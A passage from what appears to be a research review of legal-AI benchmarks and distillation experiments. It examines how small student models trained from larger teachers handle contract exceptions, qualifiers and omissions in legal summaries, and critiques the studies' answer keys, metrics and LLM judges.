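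Gemini 2.5 Flash's first score is high because the model flagged nearly every document. Its scores imply that about half of the documents were unaltered and that it flagged about 95% of those. GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance, flagging about 49% of documents with omissions and 81% of those without.

Insensitivity to small edits can't explain a result below chance. The set-up may be partly responsible, since real contracts can contain discrepancies that nobody planted, and a model that reports one loses a point. The researchers also supplied both the original and the altered contract for this task, which is odd because an ordinary text comparison would find every edit. The minimal-pair test described earlier would have exposed a model that always answers "yes".

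The differences between types are therefore hard to interpret and small, at most 11 points for any model. The source of the contract made a larger difference. Llama flagged 68% of the omissions in commercial contracts but 17% in ContractNLI, a collection of confidentiality agreements. When the models saw only the altered document and had to classify the contradiction as internal, external or absent, GPT-4o-mini rose from last place to first on structural flaws in commercial contracts, with 64%.

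CLAUSE doesn't show how detection varies with model size, because it doesn't test any design at more than one size. Its labels should also be used with care, because the only legal expert reviewed the categories and not the individual edits, although three language-technology researchers accepted 98.6% of the alterations they checked. CLAUSE could still save much of the work of building a test for student models, provided that lawyers check the altered clauses taken from it.

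### Missed clauses in ContractEval

A model can't apply an exception that it fails to find. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models whole commercial contracts and asked them to copy out the sentences that answer questions such as "On what date is the contract effective?" The models were told to reply "no related clause" if there were no such sentences. The test has 4,128 questions on 102 contracts, and about 70% of the questions have no relevant clause.

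The main score, F1, combines the share of a model's extracts that are correct with the share of relevant clauses it finds. An extract counts as correct only if it covers the whole passage that legal annotators marked. The table also shows how often models replied "no related clause" when there was one. Some Qwen3 models ran with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

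| Model | F1 | F1 with reasoning | False "no related clause" | The same with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.411 | 0.075 | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.530 | 0.540 | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| The same, 8-bit weights | 0.491 | 0.307 | 28.5% | 10.5% |
| The same, 4-bit weights | 0.475 | 0.187 | 30.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.473 | 0.387 | 17.4% | 11.7% |
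| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.188 | – | 0.0% | – |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.391 | – | 4.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | – | 7.1% | – |

Larger models were better overall within the Gemma family, but in the Qwen family the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14-billion-parameter one. The rate of false "no related clause" answers depended more on family than on size. Liu and colleagues call the smallest Gemma model's perfect rate impressive, but its other scores imply that only about 13% of its extracts were right and that it copied out text for most of the questions with no answer. A firm that chose a student model on this rate alone could end up with one that always extracts text, even when there is no related clause.

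For exceptions, partial extracts may be a larger problem than missed clauses. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a false "no related clause" for a quarter of the relevant passages. Judging by its scores, it copied out about 41% of them in full and returned something incomplete or wrong for the remaining third. The paper doesn't list the missing words, but an extract that stops before "except" would look complete to anyone who hadn't read the contract.

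Quantization reduced performance moderately without reasoning and severely with it. In reasoning mode, storing the weights in 4 bits cut F1 from 0.540 to 0.187, but the rate of false "no related clause" answers barely changed, so a check for missed clauses would not have detected the decline. This contrasts with Biswas and colleagues' multiple-choice questions on Saudi law, where 4-bit storage made little difference to accuracy when models answered without being given the passage.

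One of the 41 question categories covers exceptions to non-compete, exclusivity and customer non-solicitation clauses, but the paper discusses no separate result for it. It does discuss uncapped liability, on which both GPT-4.1 mini and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had an F1 close to zero. This category includes unlimited liability for particular breaches, such as a breach of confidentiality, which contracts often express as an exception to a general cap. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 on governing law, which is usually stated in a single plain sentence. The gap could reflect a weakness on exceptions, but uncapped liability is also one of the rarer or more complex categories, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

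ContractEval includes two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by the much larger R1 scored 0.475, against 0.540 for the ordinary Qwen3 of the same size in reasoning mode. The two had similar false "no related clause" rates (10.0% and 11.0%). An older 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored only 0.071. Liu and colleagues didn't test R1 itself, so their results don't show how much either distilled model lost relative to it.

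## Experiments with distilled models on contracts and statutes

*COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also used DeepSeek's R1 as a teacher, training five small models to decide whether a company's conduct complies with several contract clauses at once. This experiment and three others train small models on legal material with a larger model's help, so they provide more direct evidence about lost exceptions than tests of negation or mathematics do. Two of the four report the teacher's accuracy alongside the student's, but none reports separate scores for questions whose answer depends on an exception.

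### Six relations between clauses

Singh and colleagues first mapped how the clauses in 633 real contracts relate to one another, so that they could write questions that depend on more than one clause. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, recorded whom each clause binds, what it requires, allows or forbids, and by when. It then linked the clauses using six types of relation.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
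|---|---|---|
| Defines | One clause defines a term used in another | The definition of "Confidential Information" and the ban on disclosing it |
| Exceptions | One clause removes cases from another's general rule | A carve-out for disclosures required by law |
| Depends on | One clause applies only if another is triggered | A right to disclose that requires notice under Section 9.2 |
| Complements | Two clauses govern the same matter together | Return of files at the end of the contract, and return on request |
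| Conflicts | Two clauses may contradict each other | One allows an archive copy and the other requires destruction of all copies |
| Sequence | One step follows another | Delivery within 14 days, then inspection within seven |

A human reviewer checked the maps of ten contracts and accepted 91.4% of the links.

An algorithm then picked combinations of clauses that fit one of eight patterns likely to cause disputes. The patterns include chains of definitions, interlocking exceptions and conditions, and vague words such as "reasonable" or "material". They largely overlap with qualifiers, exceptions and cross-references.

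For each combination, GPT-4o wrote a short story about a company's conduct. Some stories describe conduct that complies but looks suspicious, such as a formal notice sent as a chat message. Others describe a breach with a good excuse. For a third group, the researchers paired the clauses with a story written for other clauses in the same contract, so the right answer is "not applicable". The resulting set, ACE, has 4,700 scenarios: 3,240 for training, 360 for tuning and 1,100 for testing.

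One clause in the collection shows how exceptions accumulate. A party must return all confidential information except information in its own analyses. Its representatives may not keep copies, except that the party may keep one copy if needed to comply with the law. In an invented scenario, the party returns everything except one copy, which an employee stores because tax law requires the party to keep it. The party has complied, but a student model that misses the last exception will answer "non-compliant".

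If the party keeps three copies instead, the right answer becomes "non-compliant". A student that misses the exception will still answer correctly, so only the first scenario tests the exception.

### Labels that models wrote and checked

GPT-4o wrote each scenario's story and its correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was then given GPT-4o's reasoning and checked the answer against the clauses. R1 wrote a reasoning trace for each training scenario, and the researchers discarded traces whose reasoning or final label contradicted the clauses.

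These filters keep many mistakes out of the training data, but they may also remove the most useful examples. If R1 misinterprets a set of interlocking exceptions, the filters remove its trace and the student is trained on fewer examples of that kind. Singh and colleagues don't report how many traces they discarded, a figure that would also have given a rough idea of the teacher's accuracy.

A legal expert reviewed 50 scenarios and found 46 labels correct, or 92% (95% Wilson interval about 81% to 97%). The wrong labels mostly involved ambiguous wording or overlapping, conflicting requirements, so the answer key is probably least reliable on the kind of clause that matters most to this report.

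The researchers also checked whether the stories give away the answers. Given the stories without the clauses, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 38.6% of the time, not much better than guessing among three options. But Claude had not been trained on thousands of these stories, and a student model trained on ACE might learn that a story with a well-argued excuse usually describes a breach. Training another student on the stories without the clauses would show how accurate it could be using only such patterns.

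### Large gains without a teacher's score

The table shows each model's accuracy before and after training, on ACE and on ContractNLI, the collection of confidentiality agreements.

| Model | ACE before | ACE after | ContractNLI before | ContractNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.2% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 42.5% | 75.8% | 53.1% | 56.9% |
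| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.8% | 78.5% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 42.4% | 78.9% | 12.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.5% | 77.6% | 45.4% | 41.8% |

On ACE the models gained between 22 and 43 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained the most, from a starting score of 34.5%. A model that always answered "compliant" would get the same score, because 380 of the 1,100 test scenarios are compliant. Llama's starting F1, averaged over the three possible answers, was 17.5%, and always answering "compliant" would give 17.1%. Llama was therefore probably giving nearly the same answer to every scenario at first, and part of its gain came from learning to use all three answers.

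Size made little difference after training. The smallest student scored within five points of the best, although it has less than a fifth as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. This could mean that a small model can learn to combine clauses well, or that much of ACE is easy once a model knows the format. For example, the 320 "not applicable" scenarios only require the student to notice that the story doesn't match the clauses. If the largest Qwen student got all of those right, its accuracy on the other 780 would be about 70%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

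Singh and colleagues give no score for R1 on ACE, so readers can't tell how close a student at 78.5% is to its teacher. They chart how common each of the eight patterns is but don't report accuracy for any of them, including exceptions and definitions. They also didn't train a student on the correct labels alone, without R1's reasoning, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from that reasoning rather than from training on the task.

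The results on ContractNLI were much weaker. Four of the five models improved, by 2 to 12 points, and the largest Llama got worse. These figures may overstate how well the students did, because 123 of ACE's contracts come from ContractNLI and some may have been in both the training and test data. ContractNLI is relevant because, as Singh and colleagues note, its known difficulties include exceptions that negate a general rule.

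ACE also supplies the relevant clauses in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether a student model can find them. The researchers describe finding them as an unsolved problem.

### A right answer that skips a qualifier

Singh and colleagues give an example from another test, based on the EU's AI Act, to show how training improved the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The example concerns SecureGuard, an AI system designed for military purposes. Only public authorities outside the EU use it, for law enforcement and judicial cooperation. The answer key lists the system as "compliant".

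The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Another provision excludes foreign authorities that use AI under law-enforcement agreements with the EU or its member states, provided they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

Before training, the model found the second exclusion and restated its conditions. It then concluded that the conduct was prohibited because the system might breach the EU's separate data protection law. This was a clear mistake, since the question was about the AI Act.

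After training, the student model relied on the first exclusion and answered "compliant", reasoning that law enforcement and judicial cooperation fall under national security. The answer matched the key and scored a point, but the reasoning ignored the word "exclusively" in the exclusion. The Act also treats law enforcement separately, in the other provision. A lawyer would want to know why a system used for police work counts as exclusively military.

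The answer key is also questionable. The researchers instructed models to answer "not applicable" where the regulations don't apply, and the regulations don't apply when there is an exclusion. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the researchers chose it as an example of success.

### Reading the passage in the Saudi law test

Biswas and colleagues report results for both teacher and student models on the same 500 questions. Each cell below shows accuracy with the legal passage before the slash and accuracy without it after the slash.

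| Model | FANAR-9B as teacher | JAIS-8B as teacher | Qwen2.5-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98.8% / 77.2% | 95.8% / 76.4% | 98.6% / 78.2% |
| Student, about 7 billion parameters | 97.8% / 76.6% | 96.8% / 74.4% | 96.2% / 76.4% |
| About 3 billion | 87.4% / 73.6% | 94.4% / 70.2% | 73.6% / 66.6% |
| About 1.5 billion | 81.4% / 59.4% | 90.8% / 66.4% | 66.4% / 63.2% |
| About 0.5 billion | 53.2% / 52.8% | 72.4% / 47.6% | 38.8% / 36.4% |

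The researchers trained copies of the same Qwen2.5 models on answers from either FANAR or Qwen, two teachers that were about equally accurate. When given the passage, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 87.4% if trained on FANAR's answers and 73.6% if trained on Qwen's. Both students were the same size, so size can't explain the 14-point difference. Chance may account for some of it, because the researchers trained each student only once.

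The 7-billion-parameter students score very close to their teachers, but distillation contributed little to this. Before any legal training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 97.4% with the passage and 76.0% without it. Distillation from Qwen or FANAR raised or lowered these scores by about a point at most.

The table also includes a comparison that is rare in this field, between a teacher and a student built from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen teacher was fine-tuned on the correct answers and explanations, and its largest student was trained on the teacher's answers. The student scored 2.4 points lower with the passage and 1.8 points lower without it. On 500 questions, these differences amount to 12 and 9 answers and could be chance, so any loss in accuracy from learning from a teacher was small here. The two kinds of training were also more similar than they may seem, because the teacher had already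 trained on the correct answers to the questions it labelled for the student.

### Why a copied answer does not test a qualifier

In 270 of the 500 questions (54%), the right option appears word for word in the passage. For example, one question asks what a sharecropping contract may not stipulate about a party's share. According to the passage, the contract may not set the share as a non-proportional amount or as the produce of a particular part of the land. The right option repeats those words, and none of the other three options appears in the passage as printed.

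A student can get this right by choosing the option that appears in the passage, even if it ignores "not" in both the question and the passage. To test the qualifier, the passage would have to contain at least two of the options, as in "The share must be an undivided proportion of the produce and may not be a non-proportional amount." Only "must" and "may not" would then separate the right option from a wrong one.

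Copying does not fully explain the high scores. Biswas and colleagues split the results of one model, the 4-bit version of FANAR-9B, by whether the answer was copied from the passage. The model correctly answered 268 of the 270 questions with copied answers and 227 of the other 230. Some of those 230 answers may still be simple paraphrases, and the model may have known others without the passage.

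They did not split the students' results in the same way, but the smallest Qwen student got a total of 194 questions right when given the passage, so it missed at least 76 questions whose answers appeared there word for word. A model that misses such questions has trouble with basic reading or with the answer format, so subtle legal wording can't explain its low score.

### Distillation and quantization at the same memory

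When given the passage, every quantized model scored between 97.4% and 99.2%, while the distilled students scored between 38.8% and 97.8%. A firm with limited hardware can compare distillation and quantization more directly by looking at models that need about the same amount of memory.

| Model | Memory | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 5.1 GB | 98.6% | 77.8% |
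| Qwen2.5-3B, distilled from Qwen | 5.8 GB | 73.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, distilled from FANAR | 5.8 GB | 87.4% | 73.6% |
| JAIS-8B, 4-bit | 5.2 GB | 97.4% | 77.4% |
| JAIS-2.7B, distilled from JAIS | 5.0 GB | 94.4% | 70.2% |

In each family the 4-bit model did better in both conditions, though it had received an extra round of legal training and the students' memory use is an estimate. For short answers about a supplied passage, a firm with 5 GB of memory available should try a 4-bit version of the large model before distilling a smaller one. This may not apply to longer outputs, because these models only had to answer with a single letter, and on ContractEval 4-bit storage severely reduced the performance of a model that wrote out its reasoning.

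### Training on a student's own mistakes

If students miss exceptions because they have practised too few of them, developers can write more practice material on that weakness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, automated this for two very small students, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. The student answers legal questions and writes out its reasoning.
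2. A larger model compares the answers with the answer key and diagnoses the mistakes. It turns each diagnosis into a general instruction for making the same mistake elsewhere, without naming the contract or clause.
3. A teacher takes a new question and one of these instructions. It writes a wrong answer that makes the mistake, then a right answer that corrects it.
4. The student judges both answers, and the researchers keep only the pairs that confuse it.

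One of the error types is "missing condition". The prompt for the second step includes an example instruction for the teacher model to ignore the condition on a limited right and treat the right as absolute. For the confidentiality clause, the wrong answer might be that a promise made by telephone is enough, because the recipient may tell professional advisers and an accountant is one. The right answer would be that it is not enough, because the duty of confidence must be in writing.

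For the fourth step, the researchers ask the student whether each answer is correct. If s is the probability it gives to "correct", as a share of its total for "correct" and "incorrect", then

difficulty = s(wrong answer) − s(right answer)

If a student model scores the wrong answer 0.7 and the right one 0.4, that pair has a difficulty of 0.3, the difference between the two scores. The researchers keep pairs whose difficulty is above a set threshold. A negative difficulty means the student already scores the right answer higher and has less to learn from the pair.

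Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers. It continues with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses both answers:

DPO loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

y⁺ is the right answer, y⁻ is the wrong one, π is the probability the student gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the student from the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls when the student raises the right answer's probability by a larger factor than the wrong one's. This trains the student on the wrong answer as well as the right one, which imitation alone would not do.

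### How close the drilled students came

Li and colleagues used two teacher models, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o, and used yes-or-no questions for every test. The last two columns give accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of consumer contracts | Qwen3-30B | 98% | 69% → 84% | 79% → 96% |
| | GPT-4o | 98% | 69% → 86% | 79% → 94% |
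| Type of contract clause | Qwen3-30B | 96% | 83% → 91% | 87% → 93% |
| | GPT-4o | 92% | 83% → 95% | 87% → 97% |
| Tax statutes (SARA) | Qwen3-30B | 86% | 59% → 74% | 66% → 73% |
| | GPT-4o | 83% | 59% → 75% | 66% → 75% |
| Privacy policies | Qwen3-30B | 83% | 30% → 81% | 47% → 85% |
| | GPT-4o | 67% | 30% → 59% | 47% → 60% |
| Powers of attorney | GPT-4o | 91% | 76% → 87% | 78% → 92% |
| Trust documents | GPT-4o | 89% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 90% |

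Every student improved on every test, and the larger student sometimes matched or passed its teacher, mainly where the questions are narrow. In the clause test, the student identifies what type of provision a clause is, which a reader can often tell without the clause's qualifiers. The two sets of financial documents each have a fixed list of questions, 13 for the first set and 12 for the second, such as whether an agent may carry out banking transactions.

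The tax statute test comes closest to testing how models handle exceptions, because the student has to decide whether a rule applies to a set of facts. The students still scored 8 to 13 points below their teachers on this test, and the larger student did no better than the smaller one. The test has only 276 questions, so small differences mean little, but the gap appears with both teachers and at both student sizes. Li and colleagues don't show which statutory conditions the students missed.

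The powers of attorney are long, so the models received only the five excerpts that a search ranked as most similar to the question. If an exception is outside those excerpts, the teacher and student will both miss it.

### What the ablation leaves open

Li and colleagues removed the DPO stage to see how much it contributed, and accuracy was lower in every setting they compared. This suggests that wrong answers are useful for training. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, and 1,000 to 2,000 training examples were usually enough, so a small legal team could probably use the method.

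The ablation doesn't show that the diagnosis matters. Testing that would require training another student with DPO on the same number of pairs, but with ordinary, untargeted mistakes. If that student did equally well, developers could skip the second step. For exceptions, a useful variant would train one student only on "missing condition" pairs and another on a random mixture, then give both the minimal-pair test.

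The pairs could also teach the student to treat every condition as decisive, and so to refuse disclosures that the contract allows. Both answers in a pair concern the same clause, so the student learns that reasoning with the condition is better than reasoning without it, but it is never trained on the clause with the condition deleted. Developers can guard against this by adding edited clauses in which the condition is missing or already met.

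The example that Li and colleagues print in full shows that a lawyer also needs to check the answers marked correct. A privacy policy says that an app may automatically collect the "Wi-Fi mac address in your area", an identifier for network equipment, and refers readers to a section on data collection and advertising for examples. The question is whether the policy describes the collection of the user's address by advertising networks or other third parties, and the answer marked correct is "yes".

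The teacher's wrong answer is based on the policy mentioning only the app. Its right answer uses the reference to the other section as proof that third parties collect the data too, and adds that nothing forbids it. After training, the student followed the reasoning in the right answer. The answer key may well be correct if the other section mentions advertising networks, but the quoted passage doesn't include that section, and a careful reader would look it up before answering. In this example, training rewarded the student for guessing what a cross-referenced section says.

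### Soft targets and legal ambiguity

The student models in these three experiments learned from text or answer letters. Kamal, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context*, argue that this is a mistake for legal text. A provision may apply under two different acts, and training on text alone (hard-label training) discards this ambiguity, much as it discarded the "if" in the earlier example.

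Their teacher, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, answered questions about Bangladeshi statutes after a search had supplied three relevant passages. For every token, the researchers stored the teacher's 50 highest probabilities at a temperature of 4. A 2-billion-parameter student first trained on the teacher's text. It then trained with a combined loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × loss on the teacher's text + λ × 4² × divergence from the teacher's probabilities

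The measure of success was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The reference texts were the teacher model's own answers to 50 questions.

| Training of the student | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Text of Gemma 2 27B, about 6,000 answers | about 0.20 |
| Reasoned answers of Gemma 3 27B, about 6,000 | about 0.20 |
| Text and probabilities of Gemma 2 9B, 2,806 answers, λ = 0.5 | 0.39 |
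| The same, λ = 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Text and probabilities of Gemma 2 9B, 9,429 answers, λ = 0.4 | 0.47 |

The results don't support Kamal and colleagues' conclusion that training on text alone can't transfer legal reasoning, because the students in the second and third rows had different teachers from the rest. A student that learned to write like a 27-billion-parameter model will share fewer words with the reference answers, which came from a 9-billion-parameter model. That would also explain why these two students scored slightly lower than a model with no training. The training data and the number of adjustable weights also differed.

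The missing comparison would have taken almost no extra work. The student was trained on the 9-billion-parameter teacher's text before it was trained on the probabilities, so scoring it between the two stages would have shown how much the probabilities added. With 2,806 answers, giving the probabilities more weight lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.39, which would be unexpected if they were the main source of the gain.

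ROUGE-L is also a poor way to test a claim about ambiguity, because it compares the student's answer with a single reference answer. Suppose the reference mentions one act, but the teacher also assigned some probability to a second. A student that preserved this ambiguity by mentioning both acts could score lower, because a smaller share of its text would match the reference.

The researchers rejected teacher answers that were very short or contained evasive phrases such as "does not provide", which removed 35% of the answers. They did this to filter out questions that the passages couldn't answer. But a correct legal answer may well say that an act does not provide an exemption, and a student model trained without such answers has little chance to learn when to give them.

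Statutory provisions in this collection are usually 300 to 500 tokens long. When the researchers split the statutes into passages of at most 256 tokens, many provisions broke off in the middle, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.47 to 0.41. Drafters often put exceptions at the end of a provision, where such a cut would separate them from the rule.

A practising lawyer rated the student's 50 answers an average of 4.16 out of 5. The most common rating, given to 32 answers, was "legally sound, minor omissions". The study doesn't list the omissions, and the lawyer didn't rate the teacher's answers, so the results don't show whether the student dropped conditions that the teacher included.

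### Three claims that need different evidence

These experiments invite three claims, and support for one is easily mistaken for support for another. The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Small model without the training | Teacher on the same questions | Questions decided by an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | No | No separate score |
| Biswas and colleagues | Only at 7 billion parameters | Yes | No separate score |
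| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No separate score |
| Kamal and colleagues | Yes | Only as the reference text | No separate score |

The best supported of the three claims is that distillation improves a small model on legal questions. Li and colleagues show this on six tests, and Singh and colleagues show it on ACE, but neither study shows that a student model learns more from a teacher than from the same number of correct answers. In the Saudi test, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already do the task gained almost nothing from distillation.

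Student models approach their teachers' performance on narrow questions about contract clauses and when they are nearly as large as their teachers. They do not on the tax statutes, and neither do most of the smaller students in the Saudi test. None of the four studies reports how often teacher and student agree.

No one has tested whether a student model handles exceptions as well as its teacher, but ACE would make a first test easy. Singh and colleagues have sorted its scenarios by pattern, including webs of exceptions and chains of definitions. Someone could run R1 and a student on the 1,100 test scenarios, leave out the "not applicable" ones, and count how many in each pattern R1 gets right and the student gets wrong. Lawyers would have to check the labels first, because most of the labeling mistakes involve ambiguous or conflicting clauses.

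## What distilled models leave out of legal summaries

A distilled model can leave an exception out of a contract summary, and the summary may still contain no incorrect sentence. When the model answers a yes-or-no question about the exception, it has to give a definite answer.

### Missing statements and false ones

A summary can misrepresent a contract by stating something the contract rules out, which is a contradiction, or by leaving out a term, which is an omission. For the confidentiality clause, "The recipient may disclose the file to advisers without notice" is a contradiction. "The recipient may disclose the file to professional advisers bound by written duties of confidence" follows Section 9.1 closely, but if the summary never mentions the notice that Section 9.2 requires, a client who relies on it will breach the contract. The summary is then false as an account of what the client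 may do, even though every sentence in it has a source in the contract.

The loss of a single word is harder to classify. A summary that allows disclosure to "advisers bound by duties of confidence" omits the word "written" and so permits more than the contract does. A strict checker would reject the sentence, because a permission with a condition doesn't imply the same permission without it. A lenient checker would accept it because 9.1 mentions the advisers and their duties.

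Both problems occur in legal work. According to *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025), language models may leave out the conditions under which a company shares personal data, and the answer can still look complete. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court work, includes a Supreme Court decision that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The model Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that stated this result correctly but left out the evidence for the finding, the court's answer to the lower court, and its note that the plaintiff's filing was still procedurally valid.

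Using a second model as a judge is not a reliable remedy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of judge on clinical notes. They removed, added or altered one fact and counted how often the judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where a coin flip would give 50%. The judges managed 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for removed ones. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and gave false alarms on 6.2% of intact ones. (The lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI output.)

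### A score that separates missing facts from wrong ones

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, apply the same fact-by-fact idea to court opinions. They use 1,049 Canadian opinions in which annotators have marked the sentences that state the issues, the court's reasons and its conclusions. These sentences make up 7.66% of the opinions but 66.51% of the human-written summaries, so a model has to find a small part of a long text. GPT-4o splits each marked passage into short facts, and a judge model decides whether the summary covers each fact, omits it or gets it wrong:

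coverage = average over marked passages of (facts covered ÷ facts in the passage)

The human-written summaries scored 0.982. With GPT-4o as judge, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with legal experts' ratings of 87 summaries, slightly better than the 0.54 for the best version of ROUGE, which counts shared words. The score's main advantage is that it shows which kind of error a model makes.

### Students trained on Canadian opinions

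Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, used this score to test distilled students. Two teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the open model Qwen3-14B, each wrote summaries of about 250 words for 1,000 other Canadian opinions. The researchers trained four Qwen3 students on these summaries and then had them summarise the 1,049 annotated opinions. For comparison, they trained the same models on experts' summaries of the 1,000 opinions. The table shows coverage.

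| Student | Untrained | Experts' summaries | GPT-5-mini's summaries | Qwen3-14B's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.408 | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.621 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.522 | 0.599 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| 4 billion | 0.631 | 0.571 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| 8 billion | 0.658 | 0.526 | 0.741 | 0.781 |

The teachers scored almost the same, 0.742 for GPT-5-mini and 0.738 for Qwen3-14B, yet students of every size did better when trained on Qwen3-14B's summaries. The researchers suggest that its text was easier for the students to learn. The untrained students' median perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model, ranged from 10 to 19 on Qwen3-14B's summaries, 14 to 29 on GPT-5-mini's and 34 to 77 on the experts'.

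This may also explain why the experts' summaries, which cover nearly everything, made the two larger models worse. Some of the smaller students trained on them wrote a single sentence, for example giving the amount of costs awarded, and nothing about the dispute. One 265-word summary by the 4-billion-parameter student was fluent but scored zero. Developers therefore can't rely on replacing the teacher's text with 1,000 human summaries to fix omissions.

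The next table gives the errors before and after training on Qwen3-14B's summaries, as a percentage of all the marked facts. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the missing facts and shows how many of the rest were wrong.

| Student | Missing | Wrong | Wrong, of facts not missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55.87% → 31.31% | 10.20% → 12.22% | 23% → 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 43.65% → 22.42% | 11.82% → 10.89% | 21% → 14% |
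| 4 billion | 31.76% → 19.78% | 12.22% → 10.37% | 18% → 13% |
| 8 billion | 30.01% → 17.40% | 11.86% → 9.05% | 17% → 11% |

Students of every size left out far fewer facts after training. The smallest student got more facts wrong (12.22%, up from 10.20%) because it covered many more. A smaller share of the facts it covered was wrong, but someone reading its summaries would still come across more false statements. Even the best student left out about one in six marked facts, nearly twice as many as it got wrong.

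Most of the improvement came from very little training. Training on only ten of Qwen3-14B's summaries raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 0.522 to 0.683 with one random sample of opinions and to 0.652 with another. Ten summaries are too few to teach a model much Canadian law, so the student more likely learned which parts of an opinion belong in a summary. Those ten examples probably won't include a rare type of exception.

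### How a student can cover more than its teacher

The 8-billion-parameter student scored 0.781 and its teacher 0.738. The student can outscore its teacher because the score compares both with the annotators' marks. The student was also trained for the task on 1,000 opinions, while the teacher was only prompted. Length could contribute too, since a longer summary has room for more facts and the score doesn't penalise extra words.

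Another possible reason is that training can average out a teacher's random omissions. Suppose a teacher mentions a notice requirement in 70% of its summaries and omits it at random from the rest. A student that learns these proportions and always writes the more probable version will mention the requirement every time. But if the teacher mentions it in only 30% of summaries, such a student will never mention it. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes both effects: a teacher can remove noise from the training data, but a student can inherit the teacher's persistent errors even when data are abundant.

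Elaraby and colleagues report missing and wrong facts only for the student models, and they don't compare a student's summaries fact by fact with its teacher's.

### Why the score cannot isolate qualifiers

The researchers print one case in full, a custody dispute divided into 13 annotated facts. The court placed the two youngest children with their mother. One of its reasons contains three facts, which are that the father was retired, that he might have more time for the children, and that this did not outweigh the other factors. The third fact limits the other two, so a summary that included only those two would seem to support the father's claim.

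The smallest student, trained on Qwen3-14B's summaries, mentioned the retirement and the free time, and the judge model credited it with all three facts. The third fact was how the court weighed the father's free time, but the judge model accepted a phrase giving him "reasonable access on alternate weekends", which describes only part of the outcome. Without that credit, the summary's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.62.

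The judge also graded the student trained on GPT-5-mini's summaries leniently, accepting "custody of Abuchi and Nneka determined by the trial judge" as a statement that the children were placed with their mother.

Even with a perfect judge, the score would not reflect the legal importance of each fact, because all facts in a passage count equally, and so do all passages. In the custody case, the limiting fact is one of three facts in one of four passages, so it is worth a twelfth of the score. Elaraby and colleagues acknowledge that some facts matter more than others. Finding out whether students lose qualifiers more often than other content would require labeling the facts that limit other facts and scoring them separately. This would take far less work than building a new test, because the marked opinions already exist.

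### What a small news summariser recovered

In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on news articles. For each article, the student wrote a short summary, chose five labels and listed topics. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, labelled 401 articles for training. Three judge models graded the results on 93 others. Chaganti trained three copies of the student and averaged their scores.

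| Output | Untrained | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, all eight checks | 56.3% | 75.1% | 88.6% |
| Summary has a specific takeaway | 37.6% | 68.5% | 89.2% |
| Article supports every claim | 69.9% | 73.1% | 95.7% |
| Sentiment label | 48.8% | 69.2% | 81.7% |
| Urgency label | 55.8% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| Framing label | 51.2% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Tone label | 32.6% | 34.1% | 77.4% |
| Depth label | 51.2% | 42.7% | 48.4% |

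The student closed 58% of the gap to its teacher on the summary as a whole, but only 12% on whether the article supported every claim. It barely improved on tone and got worse on depth. Its apparent win on urgency isn't meaningful, because always choosing the most common label would have scored about 74%.

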